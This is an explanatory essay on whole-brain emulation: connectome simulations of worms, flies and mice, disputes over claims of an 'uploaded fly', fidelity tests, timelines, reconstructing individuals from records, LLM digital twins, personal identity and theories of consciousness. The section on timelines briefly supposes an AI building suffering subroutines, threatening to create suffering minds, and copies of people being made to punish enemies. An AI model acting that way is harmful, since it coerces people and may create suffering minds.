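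Recording is harder because it requires a living brain. The usual optical method takes one to thirty pictures a second, which is too slow to catch individual spikes in many neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose studying small animals to learn how to infer what a neuron does from its structure and chemistry. Researchers could then apply the same rules to a mammal's wiring map instead of recording every cell, but nobody can do this reliably yet.

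Computing power is a smaller obstacle. The website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* estimates that simulating a brain on the human scale needs about 10^19 operations per second, which agrees with the roadmap's factors for level 4. Such estimates are uncertain. For a mouse brain, the website gives 5 × 10^15 to 10^16 operations per second, while the report gives about 10^14. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* identifies memory and the speed of the links between processors as the main hardware problems now.

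Zanichelli and colleagues also define a "minimal brain emulation". According to the website, it must include nearly all the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses, distinguish cell types and work at the speed of neural spikes. The emulation may treat each neuron as a single point, so it could be a level 4 model. They stress that a model can meet this minimum and still match the animal poorly.

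### Why the worm still has no emulation

Biologists published the wiring diagram for the nervous system of the worm C. elegans in 1986, after 15 years of work. A single modern graphics processor can simulate an insect's nervous system, which is larger than the worm's, so a shortage of computing power can't explain the delay in simulating the worm. The obstacle is a lack of data about what the worm's neurons do.

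Part of the trouble is that most of these neurons don't seem to fire spikes. They pass on signals that vary smoothly in strength, and the shape of those signals depends on ion channels, few of which researchers have measured. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, had to estimate many of the missing measurements from other species. In its simulation, signals also travelled only from the nervous system to the body, so the virtual worm could crawl, but its nervous system received no feedback about its movements.

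Worm neurons also communicate outside their synapses. The worm's genes encode over 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can act on neurons with no direct connection to the sender. To measure how much this matters, Randi and colleagues, in a 2023 study described by Zanichelli and colleagues, used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict. A model that copied every synapse correctly could therefore still send signals to the wrong places.

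Even in an animal as small as a worm, recordings of neurons are short and incomplete. One of the larger datasets follows about 150 head neurons in each of some 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes, out of a lifespan of about two weeks. Worms also bend constantly, which makes it hard to keep track of which neuron is which.

Some newer projects have had partial success. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, reproduces the worm's zigzag movement. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings of neural activity from 284 worms. Given a stretch of activity, the networks could predict roughly the next 20 seconds. They do not represent the physical workings of the neurons, so they are predictive models rather than emulations of a nervous system.

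### What the fly's wiring can do by itself

The fruit fly gives a better idea of how much wiring alone can achieve. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the connectome of a fly's brain into a working network at about level 4. Every neuron in it follows the same simple rule. Its voltage *V* rises or falls with the input it receives, and leaks back towards a resting value when the input stops:

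τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + input,

where τ sets how fast the voltage leaks away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The strength of each connection is the number of synapses multiplied by a constant, with a minus sign if the sending neuron inhibits others. Shiu's team fixed these numbers in advance. The model then predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments on real flies confirmed most of the predictions. This is impressive for a model that gives every neuron the same properties, but the predictions concerned a few well-studied pathways and not the whole life of a fly.

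In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of its virtual fly walking, grooming itself and feeding, with brain activity flickering beside it. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced: "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) was more modest and called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress". As *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains, the system repeats four steps:

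1. Something happens to the virtual fly. For instance, its leg touches sugar, which activates sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a few neurons that Eon chose by hand, and translates their activity into a command such as "walk forward".
4. Ready-made controllers in the virtual body carry out the command.

Eon simulated none of the roughly 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord that turn such commands into leg movements. The essay argues that a short list of rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that with a body like this, even a random signal could look like fly behaviour. Andregg replied to critics that uploading comes in degrees. That may be true, but viewers can't tell from the video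 how much the brain model contributed, or whether a few lines of code could have done the same.

A model can produce lifelike movement without a wiring diagram. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies under the control of a network trained to imitate real flies. Even when a model uses a real connectome, its success may come from training. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's connectome into a controller that learns to move a virtual body, and such learning can make up for what the wiring lacks.

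#### Adding the nerve cord

Later in 2026, in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues simulated 172,433 neurons from a map that includes both the brain and the nerve cord. They used Shiu's rule without adjusting it and put the network in a virtual body. Twenty simulated flies reached 95% of the 32 odour sources placed among walls in nine arenas. When the team rewired the network at random but kept each neuron's number of connections, the flies reached only 18% of the sources. When the team replayed a successful fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached 2%.

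They also tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already know, and seven behaved as they do in a real fly. Some of the failures had clear causes. A fly escapes by jumping when a large neuron called the giant fibre activates a motor neuron in the nerve cord. In the animal an electrical connection links the two, but the map includes only chemical synapses, so in the model the signal didn't reach the motor neuron until the team added the connection by hand. In another failure, a single odour activated 68% of the neurons in one memory centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly, until the team cut the strength of one class of connections to 15% of its original value.

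A second preprint casts doubt on whether the 95% shows that the wiring can guide the fly to food. In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the experiment and found that a hand-written rule did the navigating. The rule used only one number from the network, for how attractive the odour was. Rewiring would make that number unreliable and so disrupt the navigation, even if the original wiring could not steer. The comparison with rewired networks therefore shows that the wiring matters for rating how attractive an odour is, which is a much simpler task than finding a way around walls.

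Muñoz Arias also ran complete maps from a female and a male fly, and looked for behaviour that needed no such help. Sugar made both flies extend their mouthparts. When he pushed a leg joint, the leg resisted, and this reflex survived nearly every change of artificial muscle or motor. But neither fly could hold its body up, walk on six legs or stay stable in the air. The wiring produced reflexes, rhythms and simple commands, but not the coordination that turns them into ordinary behaviour. If a level 4 model with standard neurons can't make a fly stand, expecting one to reproduce a human being is optimistic, though better data about the neurons might close much of the gap.

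#### A cubic millimetre of mouse

The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The MICrONS project, which published it in 2025, had first recorded tens of thousands of neurons in the same mouse while it watched videos. Zanichelli and colleagues say that maps and recordings from the same individual are exceptionally rare, which makes this dataset especially valuable. Researchers on the project also trained an artificial neural network to predict how such neurons respond to videos, including kinds of video that were not in its training data. As with the predictions of worm activity, the network learned from recordings and did not copy the wiring. Predicting the activity of a piece of brain in this way may take much less work than emulating it.

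### Testing whether a copy is good enough

Since theory can't yet determine how much detail is necessary, Linssen and Koene propose to find out by testing. Builders would compare an emulation with the original person on many tests, then look for the model that matches best for the money available. One way to write this is to let *d*ᵢ(*m*) be the difference between model *m* and the person on test *i*, and *w*ᵢ the importance of that test. The builders choose *m* to make

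w₁d₁(m) + w₂d₂(m) + w₃d₃(m) + …

as small as possible, as long as the cost of *m* stays within their budget.

Some of the tests would measure how often neurons fire, how closely their firing is linked, and how the network responds to a stimulus. These can reveal faults in the software as well as missing biology. For example, neurons start to fire together when they shouldn't if the simulation's time steps are too large. Other tests would examine behaviour, with standard puzzles for memory, attention and planning, and questions about the person's own past. The aim is to match the person rather than to get a high score, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

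An advantage of this proposal is that nobody has to decide in advance between levels 4 and 6, because engineers could remove a feature, repeat the tests and see whether anything changed. But nobody knows which tests to include, how much weight each deserves or what score would be good enough. People could reasonably choose different weights, and Linssen and Koene expect this to lead to emulations of varying price and quality.

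Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests "a necessary, but not sufficient criterion" for an emulation's fidelity. Some brain processes have effects on behaviour that are very hard to detect without testing for them specifically. An emulation's personality might also change simply because the person has lost their body and become software, and it would be hard to tell this apart from a fault in the copy. Because scanning destroys the brain, most comparisons with the original would have to rely on tests and recordings made beforehand.

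Behavioural tests are an especially weak way to tell whether a model can suffer. The virtual flies show that a model can behave convincingly while being quite unlike the original. The Carboncopies Foundation, where Linssen and Koene work, therefore insists that builders check the network's internal activity, both while the animal is performing a task and while it isn't. Such checks would give better evidence that a model works like a brain, but not that it has experiences. Linssen and Koene acknowledge that there is no agreement on which capacities give an emulation moral status, let alone on how to test for them.

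Testing emulations could cause harm. Linssen and Koene warn that a low-fidelity emulation might be prone to mental illness, including kinds that don't exist in nature. If emulations can suffer, the first ones may have the worst lives, because builders will have to run many flawed versions to find out what is missing. A few hundred failed prototypes would fall far short of an s-risk, but a firm could cause suffering on a far larger scale if it copied a flawed model a billion times because the model passed the tests for its job.

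### When could human emulation arrive?

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the earliest year in which a million dollars would buy enough processing power for each level. They used two trends, in which the processing power a dollar buys grows tenfold every 3.7 years or every 6.4 years. The faster and slower trends gave 2019 and 2042 for level 4, 2033 and 2068 for level 5, and 2044 and 2087 for level 6. A project with a billion dollars could start 11 to 19 years sooner. They concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century.

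These dates only estimate when computers would be powerful enough. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom judged that computers could already simulate the brains of ants and fruit flies at about level 5. Eighteen years later, nobody has emulated a fly. If the same happens with human emulation, the data will arrive long after the hardware. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, considered more than hardware by simulating many futures with different assumptions about computing, funding, scanning and neuroscience. He found a significant chance of human emulation before 2064 if it is feasible at all. In the simulated futures where it came early, it usually needed less detail.

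Powerful AI could make brain emulation possible sooner. AI has already made wiring maps far cheaper, and the latest tracing programs make at least 90% fewer errors of some important kinds than earlier ones did. AI would help most by finding a reliable way to infer what a neuron does from its structure, because builders would then no longer need to record every neuron in a living human brain. It might also design the experiments and run the laboratories. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world now work directly on brain emulation, so even a modest number of AI systems capable of doing this research would greatly expand the workforce.

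Some of the work would be harder to speed up. To learn how one type of cell responds, someone has to guide a glass electrode into a living neuron and keep the cell alive, and a fly alone has thousands of types. Robots could do many of these experiments at once, but someone would have to build the robots first, and animals still take time to grow and learn. People also might not hurry, since AI this capable might leave little demand for emulated workers.

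The scenarios that depend most on human emulation involve copying particular people, such as scanning workers, reviving people whose brains were preserved, or punishing a copy of an enemy. An AI could model people to predict them, build suffering subroutines, or threaten to create other kinds of minds before human emulation is possible. Emulated animals would probably also come before emulated humans. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human, so on Sandberg and Bostrom's trends, enough computing power to emulate a mouse brain would arrive 11 to 19 years earlier, and researchers would want to practise on mice in any case. If mouse emulations can suffer, laboratories could be running large numbers of them before anyone has scanned a human brain.

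## How much must be known about one person to simulate that person?

To simulate a specific person, rather than just any human being, engineers would need to know how that person differs from everyone else. Neuroscientists disagree about whether a well-preserved brain would contain enough of this information. Letters, messages and survey answers contain far less, and even those don't survive for most people who have ever lived.

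Engineers who knew in enough detail how human brains grow and store memories could simulate a person who isn't a copy of anyone. They could choose the personal details at random, within the normal human range, and the simulated person would have a temperament and seem to remember a childhood. To simulate a particular person, such as Fred, they would also need information about Fred. They would have to acquire the general knowledge only once, but would need more information for each new person they copied. They could scan the person's brain, study the records he left or, if he left almost none, guess from what they know about people like him.

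### Reading a preserved brain

A scan lets engineers copy a brain's details without knowing which ones matter. If Fred's memory of his wedding is stored in the strengths of certain synapses, copying those strengths copies the memory, even if nobody can read it. But nobody can map the synapses of a living human brain, so the practical proposal is to preserve the brain around the time of death and scan it later.

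This can work only if long-term memories survive when the brain's activity stops. *Structural brain preservation* gives some evidence that they do. During deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, surgeons cool a patient until electrical activity in the brain stops, and afterwards the patient's long-term memory and personality are largely intact. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes worms that kept a learned behaviour after being frozen and revived, although one of the paper's authors ran that experiment and nobody has independently replicated it. In both cases the same living brain became active again, which is much easier to achieve than reading memories out of a dead brain.

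Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists about the harder task. Respondents had to imagine an animal's brain that technicians had preserved perfectly, by fixing the tissue with chemicals and then storing it at a very low temperature. The median estimates were:

- 41% that the brain would contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories;
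- 40% that someone could in theory build an emulation that reproduced the animal's memory-based behaviour, using recordings of brain activity only from other members of its species;
- 62% for the same emulation if researchers had also recorded the activity of that animal's own brain cells.

The answers behind the 41% figure clustered around 10% and 75%. About 70% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons are connected and how strongly, but they did not agree on which finer details a scan would have to capture. Specialists in memory traces were more doubtful than the rest, with a median of 30% compared with 50%, though this difference could be due to chance.

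Only 12% of the invited specialists and 7% of the other neuroscientists responded, and one author works for a foundation that promotes brain preservation. But the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for preservation had no special reason to reply.

Doctors are less optimistic. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 334 American physicians. The physicians' median estimate was a 25.5% chance that an ideally preserved brain would keep enough information for revival to be possible one day. Both surveys assume excellent preservation, but brains deteriorate quickly once blood stops flowing. Organisations have so far preserved only several hundred people.

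### How many bits is a person?

Two commenters on LessWrong, a discussion forum, argued about how much information a person contains while debating whether a superintelligent AI could bring back the dead. Both considered storing one number for each synapse, or about 10^15 numbers. The sceptic called this the barest minimum, while the enthusiast called it an upper bound, because brains are full of redundancy and a good compression method could shrink them enormously. (Sandberg and Bostrom's 8,000 terabytes for a model of individual neurons comes to about 6 × 10^16 bits, without any such compression.)

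For a lower bound, the enthusiast considered everything that a person reads, hears and says, silently or aloud, in a life of 100 years. This came to about 10^10 bits, a little over a gigabyte. A rough check supports the figure. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a survey by Zheng and Meister found that the information that changes the outcome of human tasks flows at about 10 bits per second, whether people are typing, moving or remembering. If someone is awake for two thirds of a century, the total is

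2.1 × 10^9 seconds × 10 bits per second ≈ 2 × 10^10 bits.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the figure of 10 bits per second is contested and gives about 39 for speech, which would raise the total to 8 × 10^10 bits. These figures measure what passes through a mind. The mind itself might contain less, because people forget most of what they hear, or more, because they have visual memories, physical skills and inborn temperaments that no transcript would include. So 10^10 is a reasonable guess at the scale, but not a lower bound.

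The sceptic's main objection is that nobody can reconstruct a person if far less usable information about them survives than is needed to specify them accurately enough. This objection doesn't depend on the exact amount needed. Compression reduces that amount, but it can't restore information that has been lost.

The enthusiast first replied that all human minds have a great deal in common, so engineers need to recover only what was individual. This does reduce the information needed, perhaps by a lot. The enthusiast's second reply was that many different simulations would be good enough. His grandfather died in the 1950s and left a few photographs, some letters and some poetry, and living relatives remember little about him. Any simulated person who fitted these records and memories would satisfy the family, and on the enthusiast's view nobody else's opinion counts. The sceptic answered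 that such a person would merely resemble the grandfather, and that a simulation of a remote ancestor about whom nothing is known would be worth no more to her descendants than a simulation of a stranger.

The second reply changes the goal. It gives no reason to think the grandfather's own memories can be recovered, though it may well describe what grieving families would accept.

The laws of physics, as usually understood, would in principle let someone work backwards from the present to the past, but *Resurrection through simulation*, an essay that favours reviving the dead, accepts that doing so by brute force would require impractical amounts of information and computation. Its critics point out that an AI would have to know the state of every atom on Earth and of every photon that has left it. The essay instead proposes simulating history forwards and keeping the simulation consistent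 with all the surviving evidence. This method fills the gaps with plausible details that may not be true.

### Running every candidate

Each yes-or-no fact that the evidence leaves open doubles the number of people who fit it. If *u* bits are undetermined,

number of candidates = 2^u.

Each unknown yes-or-no fact about a person doubles the number of candidates who fit the evidence, so one leaves two candidates and ten leave 1,024. If engineers know everything about Fred's grandmother except 40 such facts, like whether she was afraid of dogs and whether she ever forgave her sister, about 1.1 trillion different women fit the evidence. And 40 bits is very little information. If a person takes 10^10 bits to specify and 1% of them are missing, the number of candidates has about 30 million digits.

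A close likeness is much easier to produce than an exact copy. If the evidence makes each of the 40 answers 90% predictable, the engineers' single best guess would get 36 right on average but have only a 1.5% chance of getting all 40.

One reply to the sceptic is that a rich civilisation could run many candidates, so that at least one would probably be very close to the original. A post on another forum gives a rough guess of between a thousand and a million candidates for someone who leaves a large digital footprint, figures it describes as made up. A commenter objected that nobody would know which candidate was the right one. Running the candidates can eliminate those who contradict the records, as the particle filter eliminated false Freds, but the objection holds for the rest. No record settles the 40 open facts, so all 1.1 trillion women would pass every test.

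A builder who wants a plausible grandmother therefore needs to create only one, but a builder who wants to be sure of including the real one has to create every candidate. If each lived for 30 years, together they would live 33 trillion person-years, about eleven times the rough total for human history. They wouldn't have to suffer, since the builder could give them all comfortable lives. The builder could also save work by computing a single life up to the point where the open facts first made a difference.

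Running every candidate mind soon becomes impossible as the number of undetermined bits grows. With about 270 such bits, the candidates would outnumber the atoms in the observable universe. Engineers could therefore run them all only if they already knew almost everything about the person. Otherwise, the number of minds they run depends on when they decide to stop.

### What records can do today

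Researchers have begun to use language models to test how well records can stand in for a person. In this research, a "digital twin" is a language model that receives information about one person and predicts how that person would answer questions. It is not built from a brain.

The best-known experiment is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults about their lives for around two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person. People aren't perfectly consistent themselves, so the team repeated the survey two weeks later and calculated

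relative accuracy = share of answers the twin gets right / share of answers the person repeats.

In the original version of the study, the twins' relative accuracy was 85%. The current version uses a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and its best twins also receive the person's answers to other survey questions. These twins get 72.8% of the answers right, while the participants repeated 79.5% of their own, so the twins' relative accuracy is about 92% (72.8/79.5).

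Most of that score requires no knowledge of the individual, because giving everybody the sample's most common answer would get 59.3% right, for a relative accuracy of 75%. The twins still add a substantial amount, covering about two thirds of the gap between the most common answer's accuracy and the person's own consistency. But in five economic games played for real money, the twins' predictions were no closer to the participants' choices than the average choice was.

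In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions. They then compared the twins with the same people on less familiar questions in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They scored each prediction by how close it was to the person's answer, so a twin that answers 6 on a 7-point scale when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. Twins built from only 14 demographic facts, such as age and income, averaged 0.746, and random answers averaged 0.629.

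The full twins were better at ranking people, for example by who feels more in control of their life, but the average correlation with the real answers was still only 0.20, where 1 is perfect.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, worked out what the twins were missing. They divided each answer into three parts:

answer = average answer + stable personal difference + noise.

The noise is whatever changes when the same person answers again, so no twin could predict it. In a dataset where people had answered the same questions twice, 61% of the variation around the average was stable. The twins' predictions accounted for about 5% of the variation, less than a tenth of the stable part they could have predicted.

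Most of the stable part was specific to the question, as when someone likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes cilantro. The twins recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of it. In all four datasets Ahn and his co-authors examined, predicting that everyone would give the average answer was more accurate than using the language model.

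These results are less favourable than Park's, probably in part because the questions differed. Park's interviews directly contained the answers to about one survey question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Ahn and colleagues also found that twins did far better on policy questions than on others. A newer model may also have helped, although switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not improve results in their tests.

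Future twins will presumably be more accurate with the same records. Ahn and colleagues found that a simple statistical method that could also learn from other people's answers to the question accounted for 15% of the variation around the average, three times as much as the language model. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a method that raised the share of exactly correct answers from about 57% to 62% by picking out the relevant parts of a person's survey history.

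More material doesn't always help. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview, the accuracy of twins based on interviews alone fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four older models people's Facebook posts and had the models answer a personality questionnaire as if they were the people who wrote the posts. The posts did not consistently make the models more accurate, and longer selections did not reliably reduce their errors.

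Even a perfect score would say little about whether the twin was a copy. The main test in Park's study had 150 questions, and since random guessing gets 35% right, they had roughly three options each. A complete set of answers therefore contains at most

150 × log₂ 3 ≈ 240 bits,

compared with perhaps 10^10 for a person. An enormous number of different people could give identical answers. A twin can predict Fred's opinion of the courts without having any idea what he could see from his childhood bedroom, and nothing in its answers shows that it arrives at them the way he does. These studies measure fidelity for prediction on a narrow range of tasks, and they leave the other two kinds of fidelity untested.

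If someone left almost no records, engineers would have to rely on what similar people were usually like. They might know that a farmer died in a certain village in 1400, what people there ate and believed, and perhaps his DNA if his bones survive. That would be enough to simulate a convincing medieval farmer, but not to recreate the particular man who died.

### Is a near copy the same person?

Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time, and their theories differ on whether a copy with some details wrong would be that person.

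| View | What makes someone the same person | Verdict on a near copy |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Being the same living organism | Not you, and neither is a perfect copy |
| Soul | Having the same soul | You only if your soul goes with it, which nobody could check |
| Psychological continuity | Memories and character that carry on from yours through the right kind of cause | Possibly you if it comes from a scan, but much less plausibly if engineers guessed the details |
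| Pattern | Having the same mental organisation, whatever produced it | Closer to being you the better it matches |
| Parfit's | Much the same as psychological continuity, but identity isn't what matters | You may have some of the reasons for concern that you have about your own future |

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a machine that scans and destroys his body on Earth and builds an exact replica on Mars. He then supposes that the machine leaves the original alive. The replica is the same in both cases, so it would be strange if he were Parfit in one and someone else in the other. If the machine built two replicas, they could not both be Parfit, because they would be two people. Parfit concludes that we should care about how strongly a future person's memories, intentions and character connect to ours, rather than about identity. These connections come in degrees.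 On this view, whether a copy with 60% of your memories is "really you" may have no answer beyond a description of what it shares with you.

*Resurrection through simulation* relies on the pattern view, so it treats a rough copy of a dead person as a partial success. In the comments, one reader accepts that an upload could continue a person's life but doubts that this settles whether an identical pattern with a different causal history could too. The author replies that a mind stored as a file is just a string of bits, with no label showing where it came from. The reader could fairly answer that a perfectly forged signature has no such label either but is still a forgery. A reconstruction based on records would fall between an upload and a pattern with a separate causal history, because Fred's letters would have caused parts of it and guesswork would have supplied the rest.

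Experiments can't settle the dispute. As another commenter notes, a copy will behave as its makers designed it to and have whatever memories they gave it. If they gave it yours, it will sincerely say that it is you.

### When it matters who the simulated person is

A sentient simulation can suffer whether or not it matches a real person, so poor records don't limit the number of victims. Engineers can fill the gaps at random. For most purposes, such as cheap labour or research, simulations of invented people would work just as well as copies of real ones.

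The exceptions are motives that depend on a particular person, such as reviving a dead father or taking revenge. Whether a revival is worthwhile to the family depends on the quality of the copy. Poor records might discourage an avenger who believed that only the original could deserve punishment, but a less careful one might be satisfied with a likeness that answered to the right name. Punishing that likeness would be unjust as well as cruel, because it would suffer for something that somebody else did.

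Some threats also depend on identity. The threat "I will simulate you" frightens a selfish person only if he thinks the simulation would be him, or can't rule it out. Threatening to create suffering strangers requires no information about anyone.

Readers sometimes fear that they could wake up in such a simulation. For that to happen, enough information about them must survive, the simulated mind must be sentient, and it must be them in the sense that would justify the fear. If nobody preserves or scans your brain, present evidence suggests that your messages and photographs would support a rough likeness at best. Far more detailed recording of people's lives could change this. On the biological view, even a perfect copy would not be you. On the pattern view and Parfit's, a rough likeness might give you a weak reason for concern, and the less of you it contained, the weaker that reason would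 be.

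## Would a simulated person feel anything?

Whether a simulated person would feel anything depends on which theory of consciousness is true, and no experiment has settled that. Functionalists think a brain emulation would have experiences if its parts worked together in the right way. Integrated information theory implies that the same emulation would experience almost nothing on an ordinary computer. On biological views, only living things can have experiences. Even if an emulation were conscious, it might not be able to suffer.

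### Functionalism: the right organisation is enough

A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding 2 and 3 really does add 2 and 3, but a simulated storm doesn't make anything outside the computer wet. If experience is like the storm, a simulated brain wouldn't produce real pain. Functionalists think experience is more like the addition, so they think a simulated brain could produce real pain.

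In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) argue that calling something a simulation does not settle whether it is conscious. Anyone who denies that a simulated brain is conscious has to name something that consciousness requires and the simulation lacks.

They don't think correct outputs are enough, and they use a tiny system to explain why. It has two switches, *x* and *y*, which can each be 0 or 1, and it receives an input *u* at every step:

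x(t+1) = y(t),  y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t).

The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. The output is *x*. If both switches start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, the output is 0, 0, 1, 0. A lookup table could store the output for every sequence of inputs. But if someone sets *y* to 0 in the original system after the first step, the output becomes 0, 0, 0, 0. The table has no *y* to change, so it can't respond in the same way.

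Kanai and Ma require a simulation to match the brain's responses to internal interference as well as to sights and sounds. A recording of brain activity fails this test because changing one frame has no effect on the next. Their main result is that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, any system with the same organisation has the same experiences. They admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The result makes the functionalist claim more precise but doesn't show that the claim is true.

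Functionalism doesn't settle how much detail a simulated person needs, because it doesn't specify which organisation matters. More specific theories do. In global workspace theory, what matters is broadcasting across the brain. In higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state. In local recurrence theory, feedback loops in the sensory areas are enough. If one of these theories is right, a model might be able to leave out individual neurons as long as it kept the broadcasting, the self-representation or the loops. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* says that conventional computers appear able to implement workspace features.

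All these theories risk counting very small systems as conscious. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, asks whether his laptop is conscious every time it runs a program with a feedback loop. Presumably it isn't, so the theories need some further requirement, and nobody knows what it is. If that requirement is easy to meet, even a simplified model of a person, such as an AI might use for prediction, could be sentient.

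### Integrated information theory: the hardware matters

Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from features that every experience seems to have, such as being unified. According to the theory, for a physical system to have these features, its parts must affect each other so thoroughly that the whole does more than the parts would separately. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures this, and under IIT a system with no Φ has no experience.

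A computer simulating 86 billion neurons contains memory chips full of numbers, and processors that fetch a few numbers at a time, update them and put them back. It doesn't contain 86 billion things that act on each other. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains that one simulated neuron can affect another only through components such as the processor, so Φ stays low however abstractly we describe the system. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that the computer would probably break down into many parts with no meaningful causal structure, whatever software it runs. Some of its circuits might have a little Φ, but this would have nothing to do with the simulated person.

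According to integrated information theory (IIT), making a simulation more accurate would not make it conscious. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to pairs made up of a simple system and a basic computer that simulated it perfectly. The two did exactly the same things, but according to IIT they did not have the same experience, and this was true whatever the simulated system did. *Consciousness* (2014) concludes that computers running faithful simulations of the human brain "would experience next to nothing".

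One attraction of IIT is that a system's consciousness doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. It would be odd if calling a pattern of voltages "Fred's fear" made any difference to whether someone was afraid. Another attraction is the theory's proposed explanation of why the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cerebral cortex, doesn't seem to produce consciousness.

But IIT has implications that are hard to accept. Schwitzgebel notes that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would be more conscious than a human, and that a tiny change in a system's surroundings could make a huge amount of consciousness appear or vanish. Φ is also impossible to calculate in practice for most systems, which makes the theory difficult to test.

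Kanai and Ma challenge the theory's conclusion about computers more directly. They ask why the relevant parts must be pieces of hardware, when combinations of hardware variables might capture the system's organisation better. They also question the assumption that a system can be conscious at only one scale. Without that assumption, the simulated person might have experiences at the scale of simulated neurons, whatever was happening in the transistors.

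If IIT is right, we could prevent simulated people from suffering simply by running them on ordinary computers. But *What we are is more than what we do* says that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Engineers already build chips that imitate the layout of neurons, partly to save energy, so a company might move its emulations to such chips without thinking about their welfare.

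### Biological views: only living things feel

John Searle agreed that a machine could be conscious, since he thought the brain was a conscious machine. But he denied that a simulation of brain states could be conscious, however detailed it was. Closer To Truth's *AI consciousness* reports his view that consciousness requires the biological processes that the brain uses. In his most famous argument, a man in a room answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the symbols. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that following rules, which is all a computer does, can't produce understanding.

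Kanai and Ma accept that following a rulebook isn't enough. But they think that if the whole room were organised to work like the brain of someone who understands Chinese, Searle would have to say what was still missing.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth suggests what a simulated brain might lack. Computation in the standard sense is a sequence of steps in which only the order matters, so a program paused for an hour between two steps still computes the same thing. A brain that stops for an hour at body temperature dies. Brains also have continuous electric fields and chemicals that spread freely between cells. A computer can approximate these processes, but experience may depend on the processes themselves, as digestion depends on real food and real acid. Seth argues that only living systems can be conscious, though he allows that life needn't be based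 on carbon.

This view seems particularly plausible for suffering. A living body constantly repairs itself and keeps its temperature and chemistry within narrow limits, so things can go well or badly for it. Perhaps pain feels bad because the body really is in danger. A program simulating a woman's body might calculate that her blood sugar is falling without anything in the computer starving.

Schwitzgebel objects that people who tie consciousness to life describe how well the two fit together without explaining why something non-living couldn't be conscious. He imagines a solar-powered robot that finds its own energy, replaces its faulty parts and repairs its shell, and thinks it might qualify as self-maintaining. If so, their view would still count against consciousness in a data-centre emulation, which depends on technicians for power and repairs, but not in every artificial mind.

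He also thinks it would be suspiciously lucky if only creatures with our kind of nerve cells were conscious in an observable universe of about a trillion galaxies. This is a good reason to doubt that experience requires every detail of human biology. It doesn't show that computers could be conscious, because all conscious aliens might share something that computers lack.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

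The best-known argument for functionalism asks what would happen if surgeons gradually replaced someone's neurons with electronic ones. In Holden Karnofsky's version in Cold Takes, each device detects the signals that the old neuron would have received and sends out exactly the signals it would have sent. The argument can be set out like this:

1. An artificial neuron could do everything that the original did for the rest of the brain.
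2. If surgeons replaced every neuron this way, the person would behave exactly as before, including in what they said about their experiences.
3. If their experience had faded, they would have noticed, and noticing would have changed their behaviour.
4. So their experience hasn't faded.
5. Taking the artificial brain out of the head and feeding it the same signals wouldn't change that, so a simulation of the brain on a computer would be conscious.

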